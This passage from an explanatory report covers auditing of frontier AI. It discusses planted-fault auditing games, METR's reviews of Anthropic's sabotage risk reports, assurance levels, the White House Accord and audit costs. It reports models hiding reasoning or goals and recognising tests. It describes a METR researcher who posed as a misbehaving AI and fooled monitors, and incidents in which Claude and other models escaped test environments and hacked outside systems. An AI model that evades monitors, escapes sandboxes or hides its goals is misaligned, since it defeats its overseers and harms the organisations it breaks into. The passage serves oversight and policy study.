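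These results support a narrower claim than Casper and colleagues make: some faults are almost impossible to detect from outside, but deeper access helps only if it reveals something relevant that the auditor can use. The results also strengthen the case for their other recommendation, that auditors disclose their access and methods.

### How planted faults may differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In the 2025 game, a few documents explained the whole fault, which Anthropic says auditors can't expect in real life. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a natural fault may be spread more widely.

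Planting a fault can also have side effects that give auditors a clue. Some of the first AuditBench models finished their answers and then wrote the user's reply, because of an error in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the conversations they sampled, then retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

Planted faults may be harder to find in other ways. AuditBench's models were trained to hide their behaviours. Nobody trained the hiring tool to hide its penalty for employment gaps, so an auditor who thought to test for it would see it immediately.

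Grading can also be unfair to auditors. The original Llama model had its own quirks, and an auditor who reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would have got no credit for a real finding.

The experiments also leave out the possibility that a future model might recognise that it is in a test and behave well until the test is over. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to do this, and they call it an important subject for further research.

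For these reasons, AuditBench's 58% isn't the chance that an audit would find a serious fault in a commercial chatbot. The figures are more useful for comparing tools or auditors on the same set of models. To learn about natural faults, researchers could give auditors old versions of real products whose faults came to light only after release. They would need human auditors who hadn't heard of those faults and AI auditors trained before the faults became public.

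## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the most capable ones. Outsiders who review these companies have no list of planted faults to check their findings against, and they depend on the company for most of what they see. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first such reviews, examining Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage.

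### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Their main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

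According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on 20 August and took about ten weeks. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of the models' abilities. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own examples of misbehaviour, but decided this would reveal little.

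METR could ask Anthropic questions in writing and on calls. It first sent a list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It then asked for details in five areas: the accuracy of the monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, the effect of training on the model's written reasoning, and any reports from whistleblowers.

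The question about written reasoning led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 can write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

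METR relied on Anthropic to investigate its own training. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify the figures for computing power. A company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

METR's final review lists three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. METR thought that a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing down reasoning for a monitor to read. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised the tests of its behaviour as tests. Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data, which depends on the company's own precautions. METR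 gave little weight to the auditing game described earlier, because finding a broad, easily triggered fault is weak evidence that a subtle or rare one would be found.

Anthropic withheld some technical details from the public, including how it trains its models and filters their data. METR judged these redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all in the public text. METR published its list of assumptions but couldn't publish Anthropic's responses, so readers don't know which assumptions the company confirmed.

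METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It was less worried about its objections partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited, and this reason will carry less weight as models become more capable.

### The reviews that followed

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of some misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have.

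METR's criticism of an Anthropic staff survey shows why access to the underlying data matters. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But in the original responses, three had called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

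In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the broadest assessment of the year. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

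According to METR, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Acting as a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. The test gave METR much better evidence about the monitors than a written description could have.

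Later reviews didn't always involve deeper access. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mostly on information from Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

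That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company had promised stronger outside assessment in September, when it also signed the White House Accord. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

On 5 November, METR published two reports from a high-access assessment of Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating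 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording wasn't false, but only someone with access to the private report could see how much uncertainty it left out.

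The table compares five METR reviews of Anthropic's models or risk reports.

| Published | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal data, written and spoken answers, one interview to check them | Reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
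| September 2026 | Ten business days of API access, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit the text |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| November 2026 (research speed) | Extensive confidential data | Could redact confidential information; removed most of the key evidence |

METR had its deepest access to Anthropic in the last of these reviews, which is also the one the public can check least. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence, which is an improvement on a company's right to veto the whole review. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

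### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Main additions to access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few confidential documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff |
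| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use, comparing decisions with policy |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any relevant employee, system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them |
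| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; data centres, at short notice | Checks on the chips themselves, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers |

At **AAL-1**, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between paperwork and practice, and anything the company hides. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like the accountants' limited assurance, this conclusion means only that the auditor found nothing.

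**AAL-2** auditors can also catch careless safety work, cherry-picked test results, and departures from policy in the areas they examine. They assume that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up. A typical conclusion would be that they reproduced the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

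At **AAL-3**, auditors should detect most concealment. They might conclude that they can see every major training run and that the computing records rule out a secret run above an agreed size. Their assurance would fail if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with others.

**AAL-4** is for people who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. Auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards. They might conclude, for example, that a company has kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They should miss only cheating that uses wholly new tricks or exploits unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography.

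Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many contributors list METR as their employer, but the rating is unflattering and fits a ten-week review that relied heavily on the company's own statements. METR collected no new measurements of the models for this review, so it arguably did less testing than the description of AAL-1 suggests, but it examined the company's internal reasoning in more detail. Two AAL-1 audits may therefore miss quite different problems.

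The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It doesn't recommend the highest level in every case because costs rise with each level.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

A fictional developer sells a coding assistant. In June, an auditor spends three weeks asking the assistant for help with cyberattacks, and it refuses 990 of 1,000 requests. The auditor correctly reports that the assistant nearly always refuses such requests. Concluding from this that the company is safe would be a mistake of the kind Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make it.

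The auditor may not have seen the company's riskiest system. The engineers might also use a stronger, unreleased model that rarely refuses anything and can edit the company's code. If that model misbehaved, it could do far more damage than the public assistant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers an unreleased "Model 2" alongside Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, speculates that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

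The product may also change after the audit. In July the company lets its assistant run programs and search the web, and loosens a filter that had annoyed customers. The underlying model is still the one the auditor tested, but the assistant can now carry out an attack instead of just describing one.

Responses that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. A criminal could ask an assistant for 20 short pieces of code in 20 separate conversations. Each piece is harmless, so the assistant has no reason to refuse, but together they make a working attack. An auditor who tests requests one at a time could send a million of them without discovering this.

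Finally, a company may secure its model weights poorly even if it protects its public service well. A thief who copies the weights from a research server can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. The June test would provide almost no evidence of what the stolen copy might do.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Examining the hardware can help reveal a model that the company didn't mention. If the models on the company's list account for only 70% of the computing power it used, the auditor can ask what the other 30% was for. This is like comparing PIP's purchases of silicone with its output of implants. They warn, however, that accounting for computing power is technically difficult. At the lower levels, auditors will probably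 have to take the company's figures on trust.

### Are the higher levels on schedule?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

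AAL-2 seems to be behind schedule. METR's spring assessment had some of its features, including access to internal models and confidential records, and direct tests of safeguards. The "employee-like access" now available at one company, Anthropic, may go beyond AAL-2 in some respects. But METR's November assessment came out three weeks after Anthropic announced that access, and concentrated on the speed of AI research. An AAL-2 audit, which has yet to follow, would take months and cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

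AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires auditors who can examine anything they consider important, stay for years and are paid by someone other than the company. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company can take it away. AAL-4 is even further off because it depends on secure chips and logging tools, and in January the AAL paper called it infeasible.

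### Audit results that expire

Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each week of changing something that invalidates an auditor's conclusion. After 13 weeks, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.95<sup>13</sup>, or about 51%. After a year, it is 7%.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show how quickly a review can go out of date. The report described the company's models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two sections, publishing one review 97 days after that date and the other 113 days after it. By then, METR had evaluated Mythos 5.1. The reviews were still useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but less useful for judging the risk from its newest models.

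Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine parts that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the live service. METR already does some reviews outside the release cycle. It assessed four companies together in the spring, and it has also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

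They also propose that each conclusion specify the model version and safety settings it applies to and the changes that would invalidate it. If the fictional developer let its assistant run programs, June's favourable finding would not apply to the new version until an auditor had checked it. They acknowledge that experts have not yet agreed on how large a change should invalidate a finding. If every edited prompt does, nobody will be able to rely on a finding for long, but if only a new model does, the July changes will go unnoticed.

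### Can the auditors be independent?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, no lasting authority and close ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. None of this proves that METR has softened a conclusion, and several of its reviews are sharply critical. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer has been lenient with friends, which is why accountants have rules against such ties.

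Brundage and colleagues propose rules for AI auditors that borrow from accounting:

- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs.
- An audit firm may not depend heavily on one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, though the paper suggests that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.
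- Firms must keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and people who move between an auditor and a developer must observe a cooling-off period.
- The fee may not depend on the result, and standard contract terms should make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

These rules deal better with evaluators' dependence on a company's money than with their dependence on access to its models. METR did its September evaluation unpaid, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic, but an evaluator may also worry about losing access to the next model. The paper recognises this problem and says the field should make progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. It also recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would help only if customers, insurers or governments acted on the auditors' conclusion.

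Someone other than the company's managers could also choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### Secrecy, scarce auditors and immature science

Developers have good reason to worry about showing outsiders their secrets, since a leak could help competitors or give criminals a stolen model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to accountants and potential buyers under strict conditions. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and different auditors could see different parts of the system. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.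 An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. An arbitrator would have been useful in the November assessment, where Anthropic decided what to redact.

Some of the technology for confidential testing is also immature. One system lets an auditor run tests without seeing the company's model or revealing the questions. Its developers have tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

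The shortage of qualified auditors may take longer to fix. An audit could need experts in biology, computer security, AI behaviour and company management, and many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in its developers. The paper proposes building teams from several organisations under one lead auditor, setting up an accreditation scheme and training academic researchers to help. Recent employees of a developer could help with narrow technical questions without leading the audit. This would widen the pool but involve more people with conflicts of interest, so readers of the audit would need to know who did which work.

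Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A company's models may also do well on safety tests because training has taught them to pass those tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the science.

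Brundage and colleagues agree that there are no accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They recommend setting durable goals and letting auditors update their methods as the science improves. This is reasonable for questions auditors can already answer, such as whether a company followed its release procedure or reported a survey correctly. It doesn't help much in determining whether a model is hiding dangerous goals, because there is no reliable test for that, and more access and stricter independence can't make up for the lack of one. Cotra's preferred remedy is to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue over it, but in November most of the key evidence stayed secret.

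## The White House Accord's external auditors

Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outside reviewers in. On 29 September 2026, six of them promised President Trump that they would each have an outside auditor. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX; Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

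### What the companies agreed to

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
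2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

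The fourth layer could matter as much as the third. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find such warnings harder to ignore if they also went to a board committee, but that depends on how independent the directors are. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta and can therefore decide who sits on its board.

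### The December deadlines

The accord itself set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up a safety team, appoint an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
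| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards for those controls, and to try to get a committee of independent directors together to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all its own deadlines before its auditor had examined anything. The directors who meet in January may have little information except the company's own account.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards. Auditors who arrive before the standards are final could point out gaps in the draft, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to design. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid doing both, but the accord has no such rule.

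The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Anthropic has the most obvious candidates because it already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but it is unclear whether any of them will do the accord's audit. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would allow a research group like METR as well as an accounting firm.

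### How stringent does the audit have to be?

The accord settles very few of the questions that determine an audit's depth.

| Question | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Who may do the audit? | Someone independent and external, with no definition of either word and no required qualifications |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company hires the auditor; there is no separate source of payment |
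| What may the auditor see? | No minimum access |
| Which criteria apply? | None yet; the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices |
| Must the auditor test the models? | Not expressly; the task is to assess whether the controls work |
| Who gets the results? | The board committee; there is no duty to publish |
| What follows a bad finding? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem; there is no penalty and no duty to delay a release |

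The question about testing may be the most important, because a control can work as designed while the model it monitors has a fault that nobody designed a control for. The White House's December statement is worded more broadly than the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes it as saying that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this would require auditors to follow the models themselves, perhaps continuously. But the phrase appears in a statement about deadlines, and a company that wanted a narrower audit could point to the accord.

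Under the last row of the table, a company's managers and directors decide what counts as fixing a problem. If the auditor found that a model could get around its monitor, the company could retrain the model, replace the monitor or add a sentence to its incident plan. If the committee accepted the added sentence as a fix, the auditor could tell nobody else unless its contract allowed it to go to the government or the public.

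### Two audits that would both comply

Suppose a company tests its AI agents in a sealed environment, where a monitor is meant to alert staff when an agent tries to break out. Nobody at the company knows that the monitor misses 40% of attempts.

One auditor spends three weeks reading the monitoring policy, interviewing the head of the team and checking 25 randomly chosen alerts from the past year. Staff investigated all 25 within a day, as the policy requires, and the auditor reports that the control is working. But the sample contained only attempts that the monitor had caught, so even 1,000 alerts could not have revealed that it was missing others.

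Another auditor stays for four months and stages its own break-outs. If it makes ten separate attempts, the chance that the monitor catches them all is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The auditor would almost certainly discover the fault in its first week. It could spend the remaining time searching the logs for real attempts that the monitor missed and checking whether the company's unreleased models have a monitor at all.

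Both auditors are independent outsiders who assessed whether a control was working, so either audit would satisfy the accord. On the AI Assurance Levels, the first audit would fall short even of AAL-1, which includes the auditor's own tests, while the second would have several features of AAL-2. The test that exposed the fault needn't take long. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors, described earlier, was of this kind. The first auditor either wasn't allowed to run such a test or didn't think of it.

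The company could also make the light audit look complete by describing the control more narrowly. If the control is "staff investigate every alert within a day", the first auditor's favourable conclusion is correct and complete. Wheeler's main complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) is that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to use that freedom, and the audits of Gujarat's factories showed how far auditors in that position may go to please a client.

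### Criticism from the audit firms

Some of the most specific criticism has come from professional auditors of technology companies. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, an American firm that assesses cybersecurity and AI, welcomes the accord in *Schellman CEO* (2026) but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments that differ vastly in rigour.

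Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favourable report. Readers should doubt the firm's objectivity if it had helped to design the controls. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the scope excluded the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, commercial ties disclosed before the work begins, and independent checks on audit quality. The reports should also state what the auditor left out.

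Another commentary by an auditor, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), adds the commercial argument that rules protect auditors who do the work properly from competitors who don't. In the example above, the four-month auditor can't match the price of the three-week one, and the accord gives the company no reason to pay the difference. If enough companies choose on price, careful auditors will have to do less or leave the market.

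These firms have an interest in the outcome. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and Federal News Network files its commentary under the name of A-LIGN, another audit firm. Requiring accredited auditors would bring these firms work and might shut out a research group like METR, which has done the deepest published reviews so far. Accreditation doesn't guarantee much technical skill either, as the entry requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors show. The firms' diagnosis is still right, as anyone can check against the one-page text. Their remedy needs more care, because disclosing conflicts and stating the scope would improve any audit, but a licence modelled on existing certifiers could favour process audits over tests of the models.

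Desai accepts that the work needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to judge governance, controls and evidence. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC recently announced a service that tries to combine the two. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a firm's controls over matters such as security, with a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents. The tests run every quarter, so they would catch a change like the hiring tool's new scoring model within about three months if they covered the fault.

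Politicians and campaigners have raised broader objections. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated the pledge, and that it had no penalties and no timeline (Khanna, 2026). The December dates have since partly addressed the lack of a timeline. Khanna also compared the accord to letting drug manufacturers certify themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because the accord calls for outside auditors. American regulators also rely heavily on companies' own tests, as the FDA does with AI devices, though the FDA, unlike the accord, can keep a product off the market.

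Two weeks before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company could present a favourable report from a shallow audit in court as proof that it had been careful.

### The case for starting voluntarily

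The administration argues that the industry can govern itself and that heavy rules would hold back a technology of great economic value. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also planned to appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

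The companies put more weight on trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety is how a company earns trust, and that Zuckerberg spoke of the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. That aim is hard to reconcile with an audit whose results need not be shared beyond the board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded and called the accord only "a start". Under the accord's text, it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

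Speed is a better argument for the voluntary approach than trust is. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while the EU has had to postpone its assessments of high-risk AI. The science of testing is also immature, so a law that specified the tests now could require companies to keep using bad ones. A year of varied audits might show which methods find faults.

But people would learn from those audits only if they could read them, and the accord doesn't require that. Immature science doesn't explain the other gaps either. Lawmakers or the companies themselves could require auditors to disclose their fees, their access and their past work for the client, even while questions about how to test a model remain unsettled.

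### What the EU and the states require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

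The code demands more model testing than the accord does. Under the code, companies also include any available evaluators' reports in their submissions to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can see them. The accord is broader in that its auditors are supposed to assess how well a company's controls work. The accord may make the most difference at Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure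 to follow its own framework. A company could therefore make its accord audit, otherwise only a moral promise, legally binding by writing it into that framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and does not require an outside audit.

Illinois has gone further, with an AI safety statute that requires an audit of developers. METR and others already do some of this work, so Bramwell (2026) overstates the problem in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* by objecting that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. But few of these groups could take on a full audit of a frontier developer at short notice, and the accord's six signatories have until 31 December to hire auditors from the same small pool.

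## What each level costs and when more stringency pays

The three-week audit and the four-month audit described above would both satisfy the White House Accord, but the longer one would cost several times as much. The extra money is worth spending if the deeper audit prevents more harm than it costs. Prices are easier to estimate than the harm prevented, but they vary widely and often leave out most of what a company spends.

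### What assessors charge

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the 2021 draft of the AI Act, estimates what an outside assessor would charge. Multiplying its daily rate by the number of audit days in Sensiba's guide gives a rough price for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

| Assessment | Charge | Year and basis |
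|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | Negotiated by the employer and the auditor | Local Law 144 sets no price |
| EU check of one AI system | €3,000–7,500 | 2021, European Commission |
| EU audit of a quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day | 2021, European Commission |
| ISO/IEC 42001, first audit, 10 people (5 days) | €5,000–10,000 | Calculated from Sensiba's days and the EU day rate |
| ISO/IEC 42001, first audit, 175 people (13 days) | €13,000–26,000 | Calculated in the same way |
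| FDA 510(k) | $26,067 | Fiscal year 2026, FDA |
| FDA De Novo request | $173,782 | Fiscal year 2026, FDA |
| FDA premarket approval | $579,272 | Fiscal year 2026, FDA |
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | 2026, rough estimate |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 2026, rough estimate |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | 2026, rough estimate |

Two surveillance audits before recertification, each a third as long as the first audit, would raise the ISO/IEC 42001 bill by two thirds. The ten-person company would pay about €8,300–16,700 in total, and the larger one about €21,700–43,300.

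The FDA's fee for premarket approval is 22 times its fee for a 510(k). This shows roughly how much more work the deeper review involves, but the fees don't cover the FDA's full costs, and small businesses pay less.

The figures for the AI Assurance Levels are the least certain, because nobody has yet completed an AAL-2 audit, but they are plausible given the staff such audits need. At $1,000 a day each, eight specialists working for ten weeks would cost $400,000, and 12 working for five months would cost about $1.2 million.

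### What companies spend on their own work

The assessor's fee is often the smaller part of the cost. The Commission estimated in 2021 that a company spends €6,000–7,000 once to make a system meet the AI Act's requirements, then €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs. If the company pays the recurring costs once in the first year, it spends €11,000–15,000 on its own work and €3,000–7,500 on the assessor.

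A study that supported the Commission's assessment came to a higher figure. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the study estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then applied the 17% to all AI spending and predicted that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025.

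CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the research institute that led the study, objects that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be about a tenth of the total. Even for those, a company would pay the full 17% only if it weren't already doing any of the required work. For example, a company that already tests its product's accuracy should not count that testing as a cost of the law.

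The biggest disagreement is over the quality management system. CEPS estimates that a company without one would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation reported a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business, probably by adding a year's maintenance to the set-up cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because they thought most companies making AI already had such a system. That assumption is fair for a maker of medical scanners but doubtful for a ten-person start-up that sells a hiring tool.

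These choices explain much of the difference between published figures. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission relied on the support study but excluded some of its cost categories, so the two are best treated as separate sources.

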